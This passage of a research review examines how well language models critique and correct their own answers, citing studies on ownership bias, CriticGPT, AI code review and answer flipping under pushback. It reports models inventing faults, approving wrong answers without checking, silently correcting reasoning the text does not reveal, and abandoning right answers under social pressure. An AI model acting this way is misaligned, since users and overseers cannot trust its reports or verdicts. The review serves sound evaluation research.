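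Models' stated confidence follows the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn or the user's, and asked how confident they were in that answer. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers calculated confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The researchers call this ownership bias, and to counter it they present the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence.

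This brought confidence closer to accuracy, but the test made that easy. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three in four of the answers were wrong. Any prompt that lowered an overconfident model's confidence on every answer would have improved its score, without helping it tell wrong answers from right ones.

All these experiments moved an answer without changing it. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, instead compared how well models criticise their own reasoning and other models' reasoning. Six models wrote step-by-step answers to questions about audio recordings, then marked the faulty steps in all the answers. Four did worse on their own reasoning than on other models', and two did better. Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two strongest critics, had the largest shortfalls. Every critic received the same instructions, so the shortfall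 probably has more to do with the errors themselves than with how the answers were labelled. The models may repeat their own mistakes when they act as critics, or the mistakes of strong models may be harder for any critic to spot.

### Do better models make deeper errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models' errors are harder to fix, at least for the models that made them. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school maths questions, then asked each model to check its own wrong solutions and correct any errors. In a separate test, Li let the models check and solve again for up to three rounds.

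| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Fixed after one check | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox, because the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li's error depth hypothesis is that weaker models often make arithmetic mistakes, which they can catch on a second look. Stronger models rarely make these mistakes, so their remaining errors tend to come from misreading a problem or reasoning badly about it, and they may misread it again when they check. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

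The evidence from the single check is weak. If DeepSeek had fixed errors at the same rate as the other two models, it would have fixed eight or nine instead of five, so the paradox depends on a difference of three or four maths problems. The gap over three rounds is much larger. But Li tested only answers already known to be wrong, and on those a model can do well just by changing its answer until it reaches the right one. Li also relied on the models to classify their own errors, and all three models are several generations old.

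Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in more models, including newer ones. Training to reason made Qwen models better at solving problems, but it also made them more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from another check because they have already checked their work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

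### Planted errors and natural ones

In other experiments, models seem much better at correcting their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on maths problems. Each model began a solution, another model inserted an error into it, and the original model then continued as if the error were its own. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B noticed the conflict and switched to the right rate.

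On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 96% without the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two large models without reasoning training, did so a little over 40% of the time, and three smaller models about 10%. Tsui also found that reasoning models recover well and that other models often fail to correct themselves.

Some models recover from an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and one Qwen3 model. In one case, the mistake led to a total of $20 in the reasoning, but the final answer was the correct $18. In 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer. They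 openly corrected the planted error in fewer than 6%.

The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues tested for memorisation by writing new problems. They tested whether the models were starting over by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and separately by making the final answer begin with a phrase referring back to that reasoning. The silent recoveries continued in all these tests.

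Phan and colleagues then looked for a sign of the error in the networks' activations, the lists of numbers a network produces as it processes text. They averaged the activations for final answers that recovered from a planted error without mentioning it, and subtracted the average for answers that followed correct reasoning. Adding the difference, which they call the critique vector, to a model's activations made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. So the networks contain a signal related to error that does not always appear in the reasoning text, and developers may be able to strengthen it.

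But silent recovery was much rarer when the errors were natural. Without planted mistakes, the models' reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 1.5% to 17.5% of problems, depending on the model and dataset. The final answer was right in at most 11% of those cases, close to the 4% to 11% of natural errors that models corrected in Tsui's test.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch because they clash with what the model would have written. A model that can add has no trouble with 3 + 4, and the correct overtime rate was in the problem. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may make recovery artificially simple. A natural error comes from the model's own tendencies, which can also lead it to approve the error later. Natural errors are therefore a better guide to how often self-critique will catch real mistakes, though planted ones are easier to study.

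### What each remedy removes

Common remedies change the critic's input, the critic itself, or the kind of evidence behind the ruling.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Present the answer as the user's | The sign that the model wrote it | The earlier conversation and the model's misconceptions |
| Review it in a fresh context | That sign and the earlier conversation | The model's misconceptions |
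| Use a different model as critic | Some of the misconceptions as well | Misconceptions that both models have |
| Run an external check | Reliance on a model's judgement | Anything the check doesn't cover |

It takes almost no effort to present the answer as the user's, but Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that doing so will usually fix only a small share of mistakes. It also requires moving the text into the user's message, since just adding a sentence that names another author had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments.

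A fresh context should help more, because it also removes the reasoning that led to the error. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A fresh copy that saw only the finished piece found 27% of the errors, and a review with the full history in context found 28%. A second review in that same context found 23%, and a smaller share of its objections matched a planted error. On a score combining the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct, the fresh review clearly beat the second review but not the single review. Song originally reported a clear win over both, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

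Fresh contexts helped more in Khullar and colleagues' coding test than in Song's test, possibly because the models in the coding test were judging their own errors. Song planted the errors, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that supported them. Even so, every kind of review in Song's test missed more than 70% of the errors.

A different model can help with misconceptions, but a fresh copy of the same model can't. In the 100-question example, a critic that shared the misconception on only four of the 12 questions would cut the error rate among approved answers from 13% to under 5%. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that critics from a different model family brought the largest gains. A larger model is not necessarily a better critic. In one training experiment, a larger model's objections were no more useful than the smaller model's own.

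Different models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of that agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

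*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models that failed the same legal question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. A critic that reads the models' reasoning might pick the right answer more often than a vote does, but the same attractive wrong option could mislead it too.

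Brilliant's ceiling doesn't apply to a proof checker or to a program that runs the code, because these get information about correctness from outside the model. Model critics also do better on tasks where they can apply rules as these programs do. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. However, a check covers only what someone designed it to cover. If a model misreads what a program is supposed to do and also writes the tests, the tests may repeat the mistake and pass the faulty program.

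## Real faults and plausible-sounding objections

Critics can also object to answers that have nothing wrong with them. An invented objection can make a good answer worse if the system acts on it, and it wastes the time of any reader who checks it. How often critics invent faults depends partly on the prompt, because some requests for criticism produce an objection however good the answer is.

### Ways to ask for an objection

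In an open review, the user asks whether anything is wrong with the answer, and the critic can reply that nothing is. Other prompts ask for the strongest case against the conclusion. This suits disputed questions, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, because readers need the best opposing arguments even if those arguments fail. But the critic can also argue against a true conclusion, so getting an opposing case isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

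A critic can also score its counterarguments. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) presents a series of prompts for judging articles with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They ask for the article's claim and its supporting reasons, then whether there is a counterargument and, if so, what it is. The model rates each reason and counterargument from 1 to 10 for validity, and again for the credibility of its source. The words "if so" allow the critic to find nothing, and the ratings could help a reader separate strong objections from weak ones. But the model is rating objections it has just written. Chang's formula for the final score, as printed, also multiplies each item's two ratings and averages the products without subtracting the counterarguments. An article with one reason rated 8 on both scales scores 64, and adding a counterargument rated 9 on both would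 raise the score to 72.5.

Some prompts require a model to find fault with its own answer. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tell a model to act as "a pedantic quality auditor" and identify exactly three potential inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements in its answer. Another prompt then tells it to correct them all. They required three so that the model couldn't return an empty critique, but a flawless answer also gets three objections, and no step in the procedure checks whether they are sound.

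Freeman and colleagues ran this critique-and-revision process ten times on a single request for a software project plan. The same model wrote, criticised, revised and judged the plan, and it preferred the revised version every time. However, almost any project plan could use more detail, and Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the model "may identify three stylistic issues rather than three substantive ones".

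A user's stated preferences can have the same effect as a fixed number. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied AI agents that save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. One note recorded that a student wanted "brutal, honest critique" and told the agent to avoid comfortable phrases such as "looks fine". The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then assessed a sound business argument that refused to choose between retention and acquisition. Without a note, it praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy and asserted no flaw in any of ten runs. With the note, it called the same move a straw man, an attack on a position nobody holds, and it asserted a flaw with all ten versions of the note. The argument hadn't changed, so the notes must have produced the objections.

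Asking a critic to explain its verdicts can also make them less accurate. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one, and asked whether each program met its requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for corrected code if the answer was no. The models often rejected correct programs, and the prompts that asked for explanations and corrections led to more wrong verdicts. The models gave their verdicts before their explanations, so writing the explanations probably didn't mislead them. The instructions may have misled them, because everything after the question in the longest prompt describes what to do with a faulty program.

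### When an objection is evidence

As with warnings to readers, an objection is evidence that an answer is wrong only if the critic is more likely to raise it when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The strength of that evidence is easiest to work out in odds. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and its critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Before the critique, the odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. An objection multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, the rate of objections to wrong answers divided by the rate of objections to right ones:

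1/4 × (0.8/0.4) = 1/2.

Odds of 1 to 2 are a chance of one third. A critic that objects to everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its objections leave the chance of error at 20%, however convincing they sound. The critic in this example raises no objection to 52 answers, and only four of those are wrong, so when it doesn't object, the chance of error falls to about 8%. A critic that must always object can't provide this evidence.

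Some kinds of objection can be better evidence of a real fault than others. A critic that has to name three flaws might complain about vague wording in every answer but report a wrong calculation mostly when there is one. The reader then learns nothing from the number of objections, which is always three, but can still learn from their content.

Even a high likelihood ratio may not be enough when errors are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, and warns that even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than a mature product has real failures. Suppose 10 replies in 10,000 are bad, and a critic flags all ten along with 1% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 100, but staff have to read about 110 flagged replies to find the ten bad ones.

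Researchers usually score critics by precision, the share of objections that identify a real fault, and recall, the share of real faults that the objections identify. If a critic makes eight comments on a program with ten bugs, and four of them each identify a different bug, its precision is 50% and its recall is 40%. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a critic can reach perfect recall by objecting to every line, or perfect precision by naming only one obvious bug. Precision also falls as the work under review gets better, because there are fewer faults to find.

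Both measures count a misleading variable name the same as a security hole unless researchers weight faults by severity. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, therefore also reports a score in which a critical fault counts eight times as much as a minor one.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) was the founding study of how well AI critics balance catching real faults against inventing false ones. The OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

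To train CriticGPT, the researchers needed answers with known faults. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, whether it included nitpicks or bugs that didn't exist, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall ratings, and used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that this model scored highly.

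CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who reviewed the code by hand for about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The second set may have favoured people, because it contained only bugs that a person had already caught.

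The models also produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs than people did. CriticGPT produced far fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues call its rate "still quite high". They also found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

To control the trade-off, they had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

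predicted rating + *k* × number of comments.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The best setting for training other models was not known, because finding it would have meant a separate round of data collection for each setting.

In another condition, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's but had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so people helped mainly by removing bad objections.

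McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. If the figures are comparable, the odds of a serious problem were about five times as high when CriticGPT objected. They may not be comparable, because a critique can persuade a reviewer that a problem is serious when it isn't. Either way, about three quarters of the objections did not substantially lower the rating.

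### AI code review in 2026

The answers that CriticGPT reviewed were mostly short pieces of code, whereas working programmers review changes to large projects. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. All eight did worse as Kumar gave them more of the surrounding code.

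*OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduces a review tool of that name and compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using several models in each.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, several models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |

At 7% to 8% precision, a programmer reads about 13 comments to find one that matches a known problem. OpenCodeReview does better partly because it checks each comment before showing it and deletes only those that the changed code directly contradicts. This removes many false comments while keeping true ones that depend on code elsewhere in the project.

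These figures may understate precision, because a comment about a real problem counts as wrong if the problem isn't on the benchmark's list. They also don't show that critics got worse after CriticGPT, because McAleese and colleagues mostly compared critiques with one another, on code where they knew of at least one bug, while the later studies count matches against everything on a list of problems from real projects.

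Low precision has already burdened the people who check reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently closed its reward scheme for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions drove the share it could confirm below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a similar programme, citing the volume of AI-assisted reports.

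### Four ways a critique can fail

Precision and recall measure how often a critic goes wrong, but not in what way. The table uses the razor problem, in which the right price was 25 cents and PaLM 2 answered 75, to illustrate four ways a critique can fail. The objections are made up.

| Failure | First answer | Objection | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | 25 cents | "The coupon applies to each pack, so this is wrong." | Check the objection against the problem |
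| Trivial fault | 25 cents | "The price should have a dollar sign." | Ask whether fixing it would change the conclusion |
| Real fault, wrong reason | 75 cents | "This is wrong because the shop doesn't accept coupons on offers." | Compare the stated reason with the known error |
| Right diagnosis, no change | 75 cents | "The second pack was free." The revised answer is still 75 cents. | Check the revised answer |

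**Invented faults** can be hard to spot because a critic can support them with real knowledge. In one example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about circles. The reviewing model objected that 17 sets of three points would not always give 17 different circles, citing the nine-point circle, a real geometric concept. The first model accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models accept false arguments. Critics have also rejected valid solutions in studies of planning.

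Critics that are free to agree may approve too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed an answer and another could endorse it or object. In every pairing of models, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it invented objections to right ones. When critics judged correctly, they worked through the problem again themselves in 95% to 100% of reviews. When they endorsed a wrong answer, they had accepted the other model's approach without checking it in 85% to 100% of reviews.

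Using more critics doesn't necessarily expose an invented fault. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a security project in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to refute the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would help an attacker decrypt messages. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Jin and Chen propose using such tests routinely. When a model rejects a program and suggests a correction, their filter runs the original and the corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes, the tests don't support the objection.

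**Trivial faults** are real, so finding them counts in a critic's favour unless the score allows for severity. Judging severity is a separate skill from finding faults, and a critic can also treat a serious fault as minor. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports on a system of AI agents that tries to solve open mathematical problems. Its critic helped to stop wrong solutions on almost all the problems, but it accepted one proof that relied on a technical claim the cited references didn't prove. GPT-5.5 Pro later reviewed that proof and partly identified this gap but asked only for minor revisions, whereas the human referees rejected the proof. On another problem, the system's critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees judged the result correct apart from minor revisions.

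**Wrong reasons** are easy to miss when researchers check only the critic's verdict. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that counts a critique as good if it correctly says whether a solution is right. The critic's verdict was correct in 81% of cases, but people rated about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts as low quality. A critic can reach the right verdict by luck, or by noticing that something looks odd without finding the mistake.

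In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when models used external tools to complete tasks. They asked models whether the previous step contained an error and, if so, what kind, such as choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a required input. Claude 3.5 correctly judged whether there was an error 82% of the time, but identified the kind of error only 56% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 86% and 53%. A wrong label doesn't always prevent a correct repair, because Claude 3.5 chose the correct tool 85% of the time when asked to fix a faulty step. But a wrong label could mislead a person who relied on it to find the cause.

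### Whether the critique changes anything

**A critic can correctly diagnose a fault without fixing it**, and only checking the revised answer reveals this. RealCritic ignores the verdict and scores whether the critic's correction gives the right answer. It covers 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science problems, about half of them right, so a critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%.

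Tang and colleagues tested six models on correcting other models' solutions. The models averaged between 55% and 66%. They scored 85% to 94% on grade-school mathematics, but all scored below 50% on graduate-level science questions, where leaving the solutions unchanged would have produced more right answers. Four of the six did better on average when they solved the problems themselves, so their users would have done better to ask for a new answer than for a correction.

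A weakness of the method is that a critic can raise its score by solving the problem again instead of critiquing the answer. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this. When the models critiqued their own solutions, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for o1-mini, the only one trained to reason at length.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) uses a task with many right answers, unlike RealCritic, whose problems have only one. It asked eight models to come up with questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question an intuitive answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each model had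 to invent four new questions or find four existing trick questions that weren't already in published versions of the test. Three AI judges decided whether each question met the rules.

When a question failed, the same model explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed did so for the same kind of reason as the first. A few kinds of failure were very common, and Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been 75% if second failures had been drawn at random from the observed mix. So even after explaining a fault, models repeated it more often than chance would predict.

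In one case, o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads. It wrongly wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, then submitted it. On its second attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again.

Replacing the failed questions without any advice worked about as well as using two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation, did best on average, but its advantage wasn't statistically significant in six of the eight models. The gain from 23% to 44% may therefore come more from having another attempt than from the critique. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters, so some of the repeated failures may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly calls a question unoriginal could easily do the same to its replacement.

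A model can also describe its bias well without being any less biased than other models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness by three students, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. The models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state their confidence. Lee then gave them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices.

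DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114, for example writing that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. When it saw the answers without any background information, it matched 23% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

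The difference can't be entirely due to some models making more mistakes and so having more to explain. GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 also scored close to chance, but GPT-4o mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations and Grok 4.5 in only 5 of 113. How readily a model names its bias seems to depend on its style of explanation as well as on how biased its answers are. Lee used a rough measure, counting words beginning "stereotyp-", and tested only three texts, chosen because the youngest writer defied the stereotype.

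The models had no memory of earlier sessions, so their explanations could not improve later answers. The study therefore compares how models describe their errors with how often they make them in separate sessions. To test whether a diagnosis helps, Lee suggests having the model explain its mistake and then showing it the same texts in a new order, in the same conversation.

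## Keeping or abandoning an answer under its own counterargument

When a critic objects to an answer, the system has to decide whether to keep that answer. It can mistakenly give up a right answer because of an unsound objection, or keep a wrong one despite a sound objection. A system that ignores every objection never loses a right answer but never fixes a wrong one, while a system that accepts every objection fixes the errors its critic finds but loses every right answer the critic objects to.

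The share of answers a system changes after a critique doesn't show whether the changes made it more accurate. Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 questions right, then change 20 answers after a critique. If one corrects all 20 of its wrong answers and the other replaces 20 right answers with wrong ones, the first now scores 100 and the second 60, though both changed 20% of their answers. Researchers therefore need both the harm rate, which is the share of right first answers that the system changes to wrong ones, and the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects.

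*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested how models reason about images when their answers are challenged. Across 32,270 challenges, false statements raised the rate of harmful flips by 6 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with reruns without a challenge. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most resistant model, but it was also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 resisted about as well and accepted substantially more corrections.

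*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two cases by how the user responds to the model's first answer. When the answer is right, the user objects without adding any information, and the model should keep it. When the answer is wrong, the user supplies relevant evidence, and the model should change it. As the title indicates, making a model more resistant to empty objections can also make it worse at using evidence.

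### A model's own case for a wrong answer

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether models keep a correct answer when they read their own argument against it. The study used 2,052 multiple-choice questions, 36 from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style questions.

In one session, the researchers told a model to make the strongest case for a wrong option in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences. The model had to attack the other options, including the right one, and could not use hedging words such as "however". It could refuse by replying with a fixed marker. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If its answer was right, the researchers showed it the argument, told it that the argument supported another choice, and asked for the correct answer "given this new reasoning". In another version, they also told the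 model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

The table shows the share of right answers that each model abandoned, averaged over the four lengths.

| Model | Argument with no named source | Model told that it wrote the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
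| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. This is somewhat reasonable, because if a model really had reached a different answer in an earlier session, that would be a sign of guesswork, just as disagreement between repeated samples is. But these models had written the arguments on instruction, which the added note didn't mention.

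All the flips in this test were harmful because Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, and only with arguments for wrong ones. The results therefore can't show whether the models that flipped least weigh arguments well or ignore them. The wording may also have inflated the flip rates, since the full question, "what is then the correct answer?", suggests that the argument should change something. The protocol had no control in which models answered again without an argument.

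A model's willingness to argue for a false answer poorly predicted whether such an argument would change its own answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41% of the requests, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.1, yet it changed its answer after nearly all the arguments it did write.

The researchers also showed each model ten-sentence arguments written by the other models. On average, these flipped answers about as often as the model's own arguments did (48.6% against 50.2%), so using a different critic does not by itself protect a right answer. The three steadiest models wrote the most persuasive arguments for wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the most effective argument for each question, the average flip rate rose to 61.5%. Part of that rise comes from the selection itself, because they picked the arguments that had flipped the largest number of these same models. Still, a system that drafts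 several objections and acts on the most convincing one makes a similar selection.

### With reasoning switched on

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes to compare them, although the prompt allowed the models to think before answering. Longer reasoning seems to help. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. A model that had first answered correctly answered again after another model argued for a wrong option. With reasoning on, models adopted the wrong option 3.4 percentage points less often when they saw only the argument, and 10.4 points less often when they also saw the arguing model's chain of thought.

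Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models with eight rounds of pushback on every question they had answered correctly. The messages came in random order and included "Are you sure?", an insult and an appeal to what most people think, but none contained a reason to doubt the answer. Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, on a score that penalises early changes of answer most, though DeepSeek-R1 was only slightly ahead.

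The models differed widely. GPT-5.1 abandoned a right answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions (6%). Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664 (52%), although its first answers were the most accurate of the nine models. It often returned to the right answer later, and on 94 questions it switched back and forth. GPT-5.1's rate was much higher in *Who Flips?*, at 23%, but the two tests differ in both reasoning and the kind of challenge, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered more.

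More recent models also did well in *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), where a student shows correct work on an engineering problem and insists the work is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0%. All three confirmed correct work more often than they solved the problems themselves, so they must have approved some solutions to problems they got wrong. A model that approved everything would score 100%, so this measure does not show whether a model would accept a sound objection.

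### Clinging to a choice and overreacting to opposition

Chatbots can seem both too slow to correct their mistakes and too quick to give in. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, opposed it, or was hidden. In half of the conditions, the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't do this with people, who remember what they chose.

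Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its first choice, the rates were 39.2% with that choice visible and 85.0% with it hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer had come from a different model. So Gemma favored its own choice, not just any answer in the context, which fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in stated confidence.

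To measure the reaction to opposition, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The odds on B should become

(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1,

which is a probability of 63%. The model should be less confident but stay with B. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, a fall 2.6 times too large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A.

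A model can have both tendencies because they have different causes and push in opposite directions. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. When the answer was visible, opposing advice lowered that confidence about twice as much as it should have. If those averages applied to the example, the model would end at about 80 + 21 − 34 = 67%, close to the correct 63%, but only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel out.

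This complicates the case for reviewing answers in a fresh context. A fresh context removes a model's attachment to its answer, but that attachment also helped Gemma resist bad advice. But Kumaran and colleagues tested only advice that gave a choice and an accuracy figure, and a critic that also gives reasons might have a different effect. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too.

### Argument and social pressure

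A model may change its answer because of the reasons in a challenge, or just because someone disagrees. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated these effects by presenting the same disagreement in different ways. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and found cases where two models disagreed. They then challenged one model with the other's answer, choosing cases so that the challenged model was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the challenge was always right.

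| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's full reasoning, neutral tone | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| About half of that reasoning, neutral tone | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Only the other answer, neutral tone | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |

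Models yielded more often when the challenge included more of the reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. But a flat statement with no reasons, such as "The answer should be C", had the biggest effect. It made models abandon right answers more than four times as often as a neutral challenge containing the same information. The neutral prompt also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may explain part of the gap. Some deference to a flat statement is also sensible, since the user might have the answer key.

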